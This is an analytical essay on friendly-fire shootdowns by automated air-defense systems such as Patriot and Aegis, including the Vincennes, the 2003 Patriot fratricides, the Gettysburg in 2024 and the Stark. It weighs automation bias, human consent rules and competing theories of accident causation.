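Automation bias is closer to what happened. Hawley and colleagues cite Mosier and Skitka (1996), who noted that people who rely on automated decisions can become less attentive to information that contradicts those decisions. In another experiment in the review, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found that the more reliable the automation was, the more its failures harmed performance. Improving the software may therefore reduce accidents overall without solving the problem, because an operator will probably be worse at catching the errors that remain.

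Operators can also trust automation too little. Lee and Moray (1992) found that people were slow to trust automation again after it had failed. The Patriot crew that ignored 15 supposed missiles the day after shooting down the F/A-18 behaved similarly. They were apparently right, but a crew that distrustful might also have ignored a real missile.

Cummings and colleagues give a civilian example of an operator accepting a computer's suggestion without checking it. In 1995, an American Airlines captain approaching Cali, Colombia, entered the first letter of a navigation point and accepted the first suggestion, which was the wrong point, 132 miles northeast of the city. The crew knew they should have been flying straight and realized something was wrong, but they turned back too late and flew into a mountain. Only four people on board survived.

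They also describe an experiment on overload by Cummings and Guerlain (2004), in which people supervised 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. New targets appeared every two or four minutes, and 13 or 14 people provided results for each combination. Performance and situational awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12 at both rates. Studies of air traffic control found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft.

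But sixteen is not a safe limit for an air defense crew. The people in the experiment supervised their own missiles and had minutes between targets. Two tracks might overload an operator who has 15 seconds to veto an engagement.

This research bears only indirectly on the choice between consent and veto. It suggests that requiring consent protects better against inattention but not against bias, because a person who trusts the machine will consent as readily as he would withhold a veto. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found that people performed better when the division of work with the computer changed during the task than when it stayed fixed. Patriot's two modes allow a limited version of this. But a crew can also forget a change of mode, as the tactical director may have done before the F/A-18 shootdown.

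### What Patriot soldiers thought the problem was

Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot operators, trainers and evaluators, and watched nine training sessions and reviews. The 15 operators averaged 2.9 years of experience, and the eight trainers averaged 13. Each soldier ranked eight problems by how much they could harm a mission, with 8 as the worst.

An incomplete understanding of how the system works had the highest average, 6.9, and automation bias had the second lowest, 3.0. Most of the soldiers said the Army had stressed the dangers of automation bias so heavily in training that crews would not simply go along with the system when deciding whether to fire.

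The ranking may show that training had improved since 2003. But it records opinions about harm, and people who trust a machine too much have trouble noticing that they do. Warrant officers, the technical specialists among those interviewed, worried more about automation bias than the others, though the groups were too small for a reliable comparison.

The top-ranked problem could also cause automation bias. A soldier who doesn't know why the software labels a track as a missile has little basis for doubting the label, even if he has been warned many times about trusting it. Drzymala and colleagues drew a similar connection and recommended teaching operators the system's limits and why it behaves as it does.

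Vigilance is harder to teach because soldiers rarely have to watch a screen for long periods until they deploy. Their first real practice comes when the weapon is live. The more experienced soldiers recognized that operators may rely more on the automation as their attention fades during a long watch.

### How many errors must a person stop?

The effect of a human check on friendly fire depends on three numbers:

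wrongful engagements = friendly exposures × error rate × (1 − stopping rate)

An exposure is an occasion on which the system could mistake a friendly aircraft for a target. The stopping rate is the share of the machine's errors that a person catches in time. With the 41,000 coalition sorties of 2003 as exposures and the same assumed error rate of one in 10,000, the software makes about four errors. An operator who stops half of them leaves about two wrongful engagements, and one who stops 90% leaves about 0.4:

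41,000 × 1/10,000 × (1 − 0.5) ≈ 2

41,000 × 1/10,000 × (1 − 0.9) ≈ 0.4

Raising the stopping rate from 50% to 90% therefore helps as much as cutting the software's error rate to a fifth. But the same operator's stopping rate can vary, depending on what the operator can see when the machine is wrong.

Suppose that an operator stops 90% of errors when he has independent evidence, such as a working data link that shows where friendly aircraft are. When all his information comes from the same faulty track, he stops only 5%, perhaps because of a hunch. These rates are invented, like the software's error rate, but they show how quickly the benefit can disappear:

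| Errors for which the operator has only the faulty track | Overall stopping rate | Wrongful engagements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.4 |
| Half | 47.5% | 2.2 |
| Nine in ten | 13.5% | 3.5 |

The last row may be more realistic than it looks, because human and machine errors tend to coincide. Software is most likely to mislabel a jet when the evidence is misleading, for example when the jet is descending toward the battery and its transponder does not reply. A person who sees the same speed, course and missing reply is likely to be misled too.

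An average stopping rate can also be misleading, because an operator could stop nearly all the errors caused by implausible tracks and still be almost useless against a convincing one. If there were 200 false missile tracks in 2003, Patriot crews stopped about 99% of the errors, but many of those tracks probably never gave them reason to fire. The two they failed to stop looked like attacks on their own positions.

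An operator can also easily achieve a high stopping rate by refusing every shot, but that would leave the base or ship undefended. The operator has to stop the machine's errors while letting its correct recommendations through, and so needs evidence to tell them apart.

### What the human did in four shootdowns

In each of the four main cases, a person took a decision that led to the launch:

| Case | What the human did | Condition that failed |
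|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | The captain ordered the shot after hearing that the aircraft was descending | Independent information: the reports reinforced one another, and nobody corrected them from the computer's record |
| Tornado, 2003 | The crew accepted the software's missile label and fired | Independent information, and also skill, because training had taught the crew to trust the system |
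| F/A-18, 2003 | The tactical director ordered launchers to ready without meaning to fire | Skill in using the modes, followed by time once a launcher was ready |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | The captain approved firing at jets that his team took for missiles | Independent information: the carrier knew the jets were friendly, but this did not reach the cruiser's team in time |

On the Vincennes, unusually, the computer was right, so the captain needed someone to check what he was hearing against it, not a source of information independent of it. More generally, the person who consents to an engagement needs evidence independent of whatever has gone wrong, and nobody knows in advance whether that will be the software, a transponder or a colleague.

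It is harder to tell how much time the Patriot crew had in the Tornado case. The British inquiry estimated about a minute, while Hawley puts the time for the decision at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. A minute would have been enough to call up the track's speed. But if Hawley's figure is right, the crew lacked time as well as information, and better training alone might not have saved the aircraft.

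The captains and the Tornado battery's crew all had the formal authority to hold fire. But that authority matters little if training rewards early firing, or if the person has no reason to think that refusing is the right choice. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's inquiry into the Gettysburg found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Together, these problems made the captain much less likely to refuse.

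If Riggs's sources are right, the Patriot battery that held fire on the other F/A-18 in 2003 met all three conditions. It had time, flight data to examine and officers willing to delay an order to launch.

### Three F-15s over Kuwait

On March 2, 2026, local time, three U.S. Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) stated that Kuwaiti air defenses had shot down the jets by mistake while Iran was attacking with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely.

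At first, many people suspected a Patriot battery. Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait* (2026) described this as the general consensus but offered no evidence from the battery itself. By then, The Wall Street Journal had reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) says the newspaper's sources were three people familiar with initial reports.

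The fighter explanation is better supported but not established. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* noted that damage to one aircraft was consistent with an air-to-air attack, but could not confirm the report. Reuters could not verify it either, according to Newsbomb's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*. CENTCOM's phrase "air defenses" could cover either weapon.

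Little official information appears to have come out since. In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that figures from the Congressional Research Service, which advises the U.S. Congress, listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses. The U.S. military does not seem to have published the findings of its investigation.

The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* repeats the newspaper's account that one pilot launched three missiles. If the press reports are right, the incident was not a failure of automatic engagement. Kuwaiti forces were already on edge because an Iranian drone had just killed six American soldiers at a port. Like the crew of the Vincennes, they were expecting an attack when their radar showed jets flying toward them.

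The pilot would have had to decide to fire at each of the three jets, but if he had already concluded that the group was hostile, his second and third decisions would probably have repeated the first rather than independently checking it. It is unclear from the public accounts whether he had an IFF reply, an order from the ground or a clear view of the aircraft, so it is impossible to tell which condition failed.

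Even people who see a target directly can misidentify it. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots mistook two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Cummings and colleagues report that the second pilot supported the leader's identification although he was unsure of it. The crew of a radar plane had given the Black Hawks permission to enter the area, but the F-15 pilots never learned that a friendly mission was there.

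### A pause, a formality or another source of error

After 2003, the Army looked for a better way to hold Patriot's fire than putting its launchers on standby. It added a setting called Weapon Safe that requires an operator's explicit consent before the system engages a track. Hawley writes in Armed Forces Journal that this has the same effect as standby without its disadvantages. The setting also separates the order to ready a launcher from permission to fire, which had become dangerously mixed.

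Weapon Safe can guarantee a pause, but the pause only delays a mistake unless the operator uses it to check the target. Consent loosens the coupling when the target is far enough away for the operator to check its speed and height, ask another unit about it or wait to see whether it turns. A trained operator has good reason to refuse consent if a track is labeled a missile but moves at an airplane's speed.

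A practical test of a consent rule is whether the operator could plausibly learn anything in the time available that would lead them to refuse. If not, the weapon is effectively automatic. By this standard, a Patriot crew could have real control over whether to engage a distant, slow track and almost none over whether to engage a supposed missile seconds away, even in the same mode. Describing the whole battery as either under human control or not would therefore be misleading.

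People can also make a system more complex. Someone who reports a track, changes its label or switches a mode can affect another person's decision in ways neither sees. The mistaken voice reports on the Vincennes and the tactical director's order in the F/A-18 case both had this effect. Hawley and colleagues add that automation can reduce how often crew members work together, so they may be out of practice when they suddenly need to coordinate.

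The Army planned to add people to Patriot because, in Hawley's account, "two people inside a van" were no longer enough. A proposed Fire Coordination Center at battalion level would resemble the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser. A larger team could watch more of the airspace and might include someone with time to question a track. But the Vincennes had a combat information center, and its crew still gave the captain the wrong altitude.

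Hawley's team wanted evidence that the new center would give crews a more accurate picture in time to use it. The center was part of the 2006 test in which fratricides were still frequent. But the soldiers had been unable to reach the required standard beforehand, so the test could not fairly show whether the extra people were a buffer or another source of error.

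## Were these accidents built into the systems, or could better organizations and software have prevented them?

After the 2003 fratricides, the Army changed Patriot's software, training and staffing plans. In making each change, it assumed that the shootdowns had a cause somebody could remove. Perrow's theory gives a reason to doubt this, because in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, the next accident will come from a different combination of failures. Other explanations attribute accidents to how an organization trains and learns, how contractors develop its software, or how the commanding officer behaves, all of which people can change. The explanation a navy accepts determines whether it replaces the captain or pays to rewrite the software.

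### Accidents that come with the design

Scharre applies Perrow's theory to weapons that choose their own targets. He argues that a complex weapon can interact with its operators and surroundings in more ways than anyone can test beforehand, so some faults stay hidden until the weapon is in service. If the weapon is also tightly coupled, he expects accidents to be rare but, over a long enough time, inevitable.

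War adds to the danger because an enemy hides information and looks for ways to deceive the system, whereas everyone at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely. Scharre compares this with the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs helped drive a U.S. stock index down by nearly 10% in minutes. Regulators responded with rules that halt trading after a sharp fall, but nobody can halt a battle that way.

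He also argues that machines fail more uniformly than people. Thousands of weapons with the same software could all make the same mistake, which is very unlikely among thousands of soldiers. In 2003, Patriot crews stopped firing once they saw something was wrong. Scharre thinks a fully autonomous Patriot might have shot down many more jets, since the conditions behind the Tornado's loss could easily have recurred. The IFF fault the Navy found across its fleet after the Gettysburg shootdown supports his point about shared software.

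His claim that rare accidents become inevitable rests partly on arithmetic:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − error rate)^occasions

With 60 Patriot batteries each observing 41,000 sorties, a hypothetical error rate of one per million observations would give a 91% chance of at least one error.

The arithmetic is correct, but it also applies to linear systems. A simple gun with a one-in-a-million chance of breaking on each shot will also break eventually. The fact that an accident eventually happens therefore does not show that complexity caused it. Perrow's distinctive claim is that engineers cannot make a complex, tightly coupled system safe enough by finding and repairing its faults one at a time, and his critics focus mainly on this claim.

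### Is Perrow's theory too flexible?

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, argues that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, and that its concepts are too poorly defined to show which accidents belong in it. He also thinks the theory is wrong in some crucial respects, and that later attempts to broaden it with ideas about organizations and power have replaced it instead of extending it. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also object to narrow definitions and ambiguous key concepts.

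*Perrow's `System Accidents'*, a critique based on an aviation example, points out that the interface between two parts can itself count as a part. This makes the shootdowns hard to classify. On the Gettysburg, for example, IFF replies did not always attach to the tracks that CEC had formed. An analyst could call this an unexpected interaction between two systems or the failure of one component, the software that joins them, so whether it fits Perrow's category depends on how the analyst divides up the ship.

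Perrow placed technologies on his chart by judgment, and an investigator who already knows how an accident happened can nearly always list enough conditions to make it look complex. Even the El Paso's gunnery accident could be made to look complex, since it involved a drone, a gun, a second ship and an exercise plan. A good safety record cannot refute the theory because, as *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* notes, a past without normal accidents never excludes a future one.

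Perrow's defenders have a good answer to the complaint that his theory covers too few accidents. He never meant it to cover most accidents, and it is still valuable if ordinary fixes cannot prevent the few it does cover.

The lack of a measure is a harder problem, though perhaps not a permanent one. Sammarco (2005) sought measures of Perrow's attributes that engineers could apply to a computer system's requirements, when changes are still fairly cheap. If such a measure worked for Aegis or Patriot, an analyst could place them on the chart before an accident rather than after. The theory would then be testable: across many systems and years, those with high scores should have more accidents from new combinations of faults. Until somebody does this for air defenses, calling one shootdown a normal accident is an interpretation and weak evidence for the theory.

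### Organizations that rarely fail

High-reliability theory starts from the opposite observation, that some organizations run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. *Organizing for Reliability* traces the research partly to an interest in groups for whom "the first error was the last trial." These groups could not learn by trial and error, yet the best of them were nearly error free. Aircraft carriers were an early subject of the research.

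Researchers credited these organizations with a commitment to safety, a habit of learning from small failures, and deference to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. The organizations also used different lines of authority in routine, busy and emergency periods. Perrow could not find a way to combine central control with local discretion. This practice directly challenges his argument, because an organization that can switch between the two does not need both at once.

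The theory predicts that two forces with similar weapons will have different accidents if their practices differ. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, which has similar automatic functions. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and its crews trained with rote drills. In the Navy, several qualified sailors helped identify a track, and they could do this manually even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A Navy manual from 1991 warned them that IFF might malfunction.

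Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army favored the system's decisions while the Navy favored human ones, but their list of modes suggests that part of the difference is technical. An Aegis crew can separately automate IFF queries, the identification of tracks and the removal of false tracks, while Patriot has one automatic setting for identification. A sailor can therefore automate one small task and keep the rest, which is harder for a Patriot operator.

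A policy that favors human judgment can also favor firing. The same 1991 manual that taught sailors to doubt their equipment told them that if time was short and they could not get a correct IFF reply, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." Thirty-three years later, the captain of the Gettysburg approved firing at two jets whose friendly replies were missing from his team's screens, though nothing published shows that his crew was following this manual.

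Kahn and colleagues warned that neither service's approach was fail-safe, citing the Vincennes. They go too far in writing that Aegis identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft. Aegis recorded a climb and a civilian IFF code but left the operators to identify the aircraft. Still, their general warning was sound. A month after the study appeared, the Gettysburg fired on the two jets, and investigators blamed people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology, the same failing that the CSET comparison had attributed to the Army.

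The shootdown reflects worse on the Navy than on high-reliability theory, which predicts trouble when practice lapses. Seck reports that the Gettysburg and the Truman were apart for nearly 60% of their time at sea during the deployment. A strike group official told investigators that because the group exercise was shortened, the staff had to move from one item to the next with no chance to find out what didn't work and try something else.

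But the theory risks becoming as hard to disprove as Perrow's. If every organization that has an accident is judged not to have been highly reliable, no accident can count against the theory. A fair test requires assessing the organization beforehand, which the Navy had done by certifying its sailors. Task & Purpose quotes the investigators' finding that watchstanders had failed to speak up forcefully "as expected, trained on, and certified." Either the certification measured the wrong thing, or the skill had faded by the time they needed it.

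Overall accident counts are not much help here either. *US Navy reports highest number of Class A aviation, afloat mishaps in 10 years* (Ceder, 2026) describes a ten-year high in serious accidents involving aircraft and vessels. This counts against treating the whole Navy as a model of reliability, but it shows little about how well a cruiser's crew identifies aircraft.

Leveson and colleagues argue that both Perrow's theory and its rival confuse reliability with safety. A reliable weapon does the same thing every time, even if it is harmful. The Vincennes's missiles worked properly when they hit an airliner. By 2003, Patriot crews had practiced engaging early until they did it well, which made them more dangerous to a misidentified jet.

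### Software that its users saw too late

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Machine Failing* that both theories concentrate too much on what people do with a weapon in service, because engineers make many of the decisions that affect safety years earlier. According to a study of military aviation accidents that he cites, 70% to 90% of those decisions are made in the concept stage.

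Ding blames the "waterfall" method of development, in which a contractor writes the requirements, designs the software, builds it and tests it, in that order. Users first try the system near the end, when basic changes are slow and expensive. As a result, displays confuse people, some faults stay hidden because nobody used the system realistically, and others remain because fixing them would cost too much. If he is right, an investigator who looks back far enough should find either an ignored warning or a problem that users would have noticed if they had tried the system earlier.

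The 1991 Patriot failure at Dhahran, where a Scud killed 28 soldiers, fits this prediction well. A missile at 1,340 m/s moves 134 m in a tenth of a second, so even a small timing error can put the radar's predicted position far from the actual one. Specialists had a patch ready but gave it low priority because they misjudged how long crews left the computer running.

Ding reasonably concludes that such a well-understood fault was not a normal accident. He argues less convincingly that a better Army culture could not have prevented the failure, because the gap was between the users and the contractor. High-reliability theorists could reply that a learning organization tells its contractor how crews really use a weapon and presses for an urgent patch.

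His evidence on the Vincennes includes an early warning from Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked in the mid-1970s for RCA, the company that developed Aegis. Jaffe had served on ships with earlier versions of the technology. He wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and he recalls screaming at his boss about it. Jaffe says the Navy gave its feedback on the written requirements in one meeting of a few hours. After the shootdown, Admiral Crowe suggested much the same indicator.

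Jaffe told his story from memory, and hindsight may have sharpened it. That doubt applies less to a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, who finished their interviews by March 1988, four months before the shootdown. The auditors listed many limits on the testing of Aegis. In some tests, crews could work out roughly where a threat would come from, when it would arrive and what type it would be. Such tests probably gave sailors little practice with aircraft that might be harmless.

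On Patriot, Ding relies heavily on interviews with Hawley, who remembered one early control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. More seriously, operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. Nobody corrected the fault or taught operators about it, and the same mistake killed the Tornado's crew.

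Ding concedes that the F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's theory better, since developers would have had trouble discovering that nearby radars could create false missile tracks. He also argues against high-reliability theory using the 2017 collision of the destroyer John S. McCain with a tanker, which killed ten sailors. The captain did not understand some of the automated steering functions and was used to running the system in a backup mode that removed built-in safeguards. High-reliability theorists value operators who bypass procedures when they see a good reason, but operators who don't understand the software can easily bypass a procedure they should have followed.

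The main weakness of Ding's theory is that the waterfall method was so common. Ships and batteries that never fired on friendly forces also had software developed that way, so the method cannot explain why one crew had an accident and another did not. As an example of the alternative, Ding cites the planning software for the 2021 Kabul airlift, whose developers worked closely with users and fixed a serious loading problem within 12 hours. He acknowledges that this was a single mission, and a planning error there would have had milder consequences than a missile launch.

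Quick updates also carry a danger. Kahn and colleagues describe how Boeing added software to the 737 Max without adequately explaining the change to pilots, and two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. A Patriot crew whose software changed every month might face fewer old faults but have a poorer idea of what the system would do.

### The officer in command

Military inquiries usually focus on what the person with authority should have done, and there is a good case for this. A ship's captain knows the crew, decides how much to automate, and can refuse to fire. Holding one officer responsible for everything aboard gives that officer a strong reason to ask about a faulty IFF system before it contributes to an accident. Attributing an accident to contractors, trainers and admirals together may give nobody such a reason.

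The command responsibility explanation can also be tested, because it implies that a different officer with similar equipment and information would often have decided differently. The captain of the Sides did so in 1988, as did the officers of the Patriot battery that reportedly held fire on the second F/A-18 in 2003. Both comparisons are imperfect because these officers had more freedom to wait.

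The Gettysburg investigators blamed the captain most, partly because they thought he could have understood and reduced the risks from his faulty equipment and poorly prepared watch team. But they also described causes beyond his ship. The War Zone quotes them as writing that earlier decisions "both in and beyond his control" had constrained him, and that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown.

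Seck reports that the Navy relieved him in January 2025. The Washington Times writes that this followed a standard two-year tour, and that the redacted report does not indicate whether it was a punishment. Navy officials told reporters that they had taken action against all the operators involved but would not publish the results, so outsiders can't tell how the Navy divided the blame.

After the Vincennes and F/A-18 shootdowns, commanders took no disciplinary action, although far more people died. This may be consistent, because inquiries judge whether an officer acted reasonably on the information available, and a captain who is told that an aircraft is diving at his ship may reasonably fire. But an inquiry that clears him on those grounds still has to explain why the information was wrong.

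Ding thinks inquiries rarely look far enough to find that explanation, because military operators staff them and prefer not to implicate senior procurement officials. He counts more than 70 references to the captain in the 153-page Vincennes report and none to RCA. The count is a crude measure, since an inquiry into a decision to fire will naturally name the person who made it. Fogarty recommended changes to the displays but did not trace how the Navy and its contractor had settled on the old ones.

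### Where the explanations conflict

The table rates how well each explanation fits five cases. The ratings are judgments, with the same weakness as the positions on Perrow's chart.

| Case | Normal accident | High reliability | Software development | Command responsibility | How the explanations relate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Good: small errors reinforced one another | Partial: nobody checked the reports of descent | Good: displays hid the climb | Partial: the captain pursued the boats | Mostly links in one chain |
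| Dhahran, 1991 | Poor: one known fault | Partial: no urgency about the patch | Good: developers misjudged how crews used the computer | Poor: the cause lay in the software | Conflict: Perrow's theory does not fit a known fault with a known fix |
| Tornado, 2003 | Partial: several failures, but on a foreseeable path | Good: training taught crews to trust the system | Good: tests had revealed the misclassification | Poor: the crew followed the rules | Links in one chain |
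| F/A-18, 2003 | Good: false track, standby order and automatic mode combined | Partial: the director lost track of the mode | Partial: false tracks were known, their cause was not | Disputed: an inquiry board recommended a reprimand | Conflict over whether the director was careless or caught in a trap |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Good: intermittent faults met a new watch team | Good: little joint practice, unreported failures | Partial: the IFF fault was fleet-wide | Good, though others shared the blame | Links in one chain, with a conflict over the captain's share |

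The loss of the Tornado is the clearest example of an accident with a chain of causes. Changing the software's criteria, the crew's training or the rules of engagement might have saved the aircraft, so evidence for one explanation is not evidence against the others.

The explanations conflict when they lead to incompatible remedies. A high-reliability theorist might add another check after an accident, while Perrow would worry that the check creates a new way for parts of the system to interact. The standby order before the F/A-18 shootdown gives his worry some support. The disagreement over the tactical director is similar. A reprimand makes sense if he was unusually careless, but if many trained officers would have given the same order under the same pressure, punishing him leaves the conditions that led to it unchanged.

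### What "preventable" proves

Investigators called the Gettysburg shootdown preventable, and Scharre says the same of Three Mile Island and Fukushima. Someone could have prevented each by anticipating the particular way it failed. He also describes the IFF failure and the crew's excessive trust in the Tornado case as preventable, while still classing the shootdown as a normal accident. These judgments are compatible because an investigator traces the one path that led to an accident, while a crew beforehand faces every path that might lead to one.

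Suppose that 40 conditions in a strike group can each be wrong on a given night, such as a faulty IFF link or a badly briefed watch team, and that a shootdown requires four of them at once. The number of possible sets of four is:

(40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ÷ (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 91,390

Most of these combinations would be harmless. An inspector can check for each of the 40 faults, but no exercise could rehearse all 90,000-plus combinations to find the dangerous ones. So although each fault is preventable, nobody could list all the accidents they might cause together.

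The same calculation supports Perrow's critics in another way. If the Navy permanently repaired ten of the 40 conditions, only 27,405 sets of four would remain, a reduction of 70%, and nobody would need to know which combinations were dangerous. Fixing ordinary faults may therefore prevent many accidents that no one could have predicted, so the argument for better software and training is stronger than Perrow's pessimism suggests. But if the Navy instead added a safeguard that could itself fail, there would be 41 conditions and 9,880 more sets of four.

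Calling an accident preventable is a serious criticism when somebody had already identified both the fault and the harm it could do, as at Dhahran and to a large extent with the Tornado. The criticism is weaker when people knew about the separate faults but had never seen them combine. The Gettysburg case falls between the two. The ship's sailors knew that the IFF system kept failing, and anyone could have foreseen that a ship without reliable IFF might mistake a friendly jet for a missile. It was harder to foresee how that fault would combine with the night's other problems.

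The Navy has since paid for software repairs and begun 15 training initiatives, which should make a repeat of that night less likely. But Breaking Defense quotes a Navy official who could not say with full confidence that the service had addressed "every single thing that can happen." The official said that when something new happened, the Navy would analyze the cause and try to prevent a recurrence.

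## What would it cost to slow automatic engagement down?

Most of the changes after the Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns were meant to keep crews from firing at the wrong target. But checking a target takes time, which leaves less time to shoot if it really is a missile. Suppose each interceptor has a 70% chance of destroying a missile, and one miss does not make another more likely. If a ship has time for two shots, the missile gets through 9% of the time. If a ten-second check leaves time for only one shot, that rises to 30%.

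Whether a check is worth that price depends partly on how many real missiles the enemy fires. The check does more good than harm if:

wrongful shots prevented × harm of each > real missiles × share let through × harm of each

Suppose that in a war like the one in 2003, a check prevents two wrongful shots but lets through one in ten missiles that crews would otherwise have destroyed. Patriot engaged nine missiles in that war, so the check would have saved two aircraft and let in about one missile. With 900 missiles, it would let in 90. If a missile and a wrongful shot do equal harm, the check is worthwhile against fewer than 20 missiles. If a missile does ten times as much harm, the check is worthwhile only against fewer than two.

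These rates are invented, and the harm varies too much for a single figure to represent it. One Scud killed 28 soldiers at Dhahran, the Patriot missiles that hit the F/A-18 killed one pilot, and the Vincennes killed about 290 people. Still, the calculation shows why a rule that suits one campaign may be badly wrong for the next.

### USS Stark, 1987

On the evening of May 17, 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The Stark never fired a weapon, and both missiles hit, killing 37 sailors. Iraq was practically an ally of the United States at the time, and the attack was apparently a mistake.

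The investigation file released by the Department of the Navy (2018) and a 1988 commentary, the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, give this sequence, with distances in nautical miles:

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:50 | The Phalanx operator leaves for the bathroom without telling the officer in charge of the watch |
| 20:58 | The ship's radar detects the Mirage 70 miles away |
| 21:03 | An operator asks to warn the aircraft, now 43 miles away, and the officer in charge tells him to wait |
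| 21:05 | The Mirage turns toward the ship at 32.5 miles, and nobody notices |
| 21:07 | The pilot fires the first missile from 22.5 miles |
| 21:08 | The pilot fires the second missile, and the crew radios two warnings |
| 21:09 | The first missile hits, followed 20 to 30 seconds later by the second |

The Phalanx was in standby throughout the attack. The captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that he normally kept it in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. The Naval Institute's commentary says that Iraq flew 330 missions against shipping in the previous nine months and that Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day. A gun in automatic mode would have had many chances to hit one of them.

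It is harder to establish whether automatic mode would have saved the Stark. The Navy blacked out the investigators' opinions in the released file. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes their conclusion that the combat system, "if properly employed," could have defended the ship before it took the first hit. That conclusion covers all the ship's weapons and sensors, not the gun's mode specifically.

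According to the Naval Institute's commentary, Phalanx might have stopped both missiles if it had been in automatic mode and the ship had turned broadside to the attack. The missiles came from 30 degrees left of the bow, near the edge of the arc the gun could cover and possibly inside its blind zone. A 60-degree turn would have put them directly abeam, but the ship held its course throughout.

The gun may not have been working perfectly. The crew had not fired it for calibration since March 22, and a badly connected wire had made it intermittently fail one of its tests. Unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* said there was no evidence that it could not have fired in automatic mode. But there is no sign that its radar detected the missiles. Automatic mode would therefore have given the Stark a chance, but probably a poor one unless the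 ship had also turned.

The crew had about four minutes between the Mirage's turn and the first hit, which was enough time to prepare without letting a machine decide whether to fire. Three days earlier, another Mirage had come within 39 miles of the destroyer Coontz. The Coontz's crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship broadside, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The pilot never turned toward the ship, and the crew didn't fire.

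The Stark's captain believed the ship was at a higher level of readiness than his watch officers did. One sailor had also silenced an incoming-missile alarm because it went off too easily and distracted him from other signals. A warning that is too sensitive can therefore contribute to a missed attack as well as a wrongful shot.

The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reports that the Navy reprimanded Brindel and his weapons officer, and that both left the service. Less than 14 months later, the Vincennes shot down an airliner in the same region, and nobody in the chain of command recommended discipline. The facts differed, and two cases don't establish a policy, but an officer who compared them could easily have concluded that holding fire was riskier for a career than firing.

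The Israeli corvette INS Hanit was in a similar position on July 14, 2006, when a Hezbollah missile hit it off Lebanon and killed four sailors. Its missile defenses were not active because the crew had not expected Hezbollah to have such a weapon. Automatic mode might have helped, but only if someone had seen a reason to turn it on.

### A drone that no sensor detected

A defense can fail to stop a real attack because it doesn't detect the incoming weapon, because permission to fire comes too late, or because the shot misses. Loosening the rules on automatic fire helps only with late permission.

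On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. In December, the Associated Press obtained the Army's report on the attack. Neither radar nor any "other defensive measures" detected the drone, and no alarm sounded before it hit, according to the AP account in The Straits Times, *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026).

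*Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (News, 2026) cites The Washington Post's description of a jet-powered Shahed that dived vertically onto the headquarters. The military later told the families of the dead that the drone used new technology that was undetectable at the time.

The defense at Port Shuaiba did not detect the attack, so there was no track and nobody could have approved or delayed a shot. An automatic weapon would not have fired either, so the deaths there are not evidence that human consent made the defense too slow.

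The casualties may be evidence of a more basic problem, a lack of air defenses at the port. Outlook India's *Iranian Drone Attack On US Troops In Kuwait* reports that people familiar with the findings told The Washington Post several drone defense systems were in place. But one soldier told investigators that he knew of no air defense at the port. The Associated Press had earlier reported that the only U.S. cover came from a Patriot system near another base, and that the system was poorly equipped to shoot down drones. The Army concluded that "every effort" had been made to protect the troops, but survivors said commanders had ignored warnings and refused requests for more defenses. Outsiders cannot settle this dispute because more than 50 pages of the report are completely blacked out.

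The port did have one buffer, its bunkers. Soldiers had been in them since 7 a.m., but a loudspeaker announced "all clear" at about 9:38, and the drone hit around 20 minutes later. Shelter helps protect people from a weapon that goes undetected, and it doesn't delay any shot. But people in bunkers cannot do their jobs, so commanders eventually let them out.

### Buffers that commanders settle beforehand

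Some buffers against a wrongful shot take effect before an engagement starts, so they use little or none of the time available to decide whether to fire, but they have other drawbacks.

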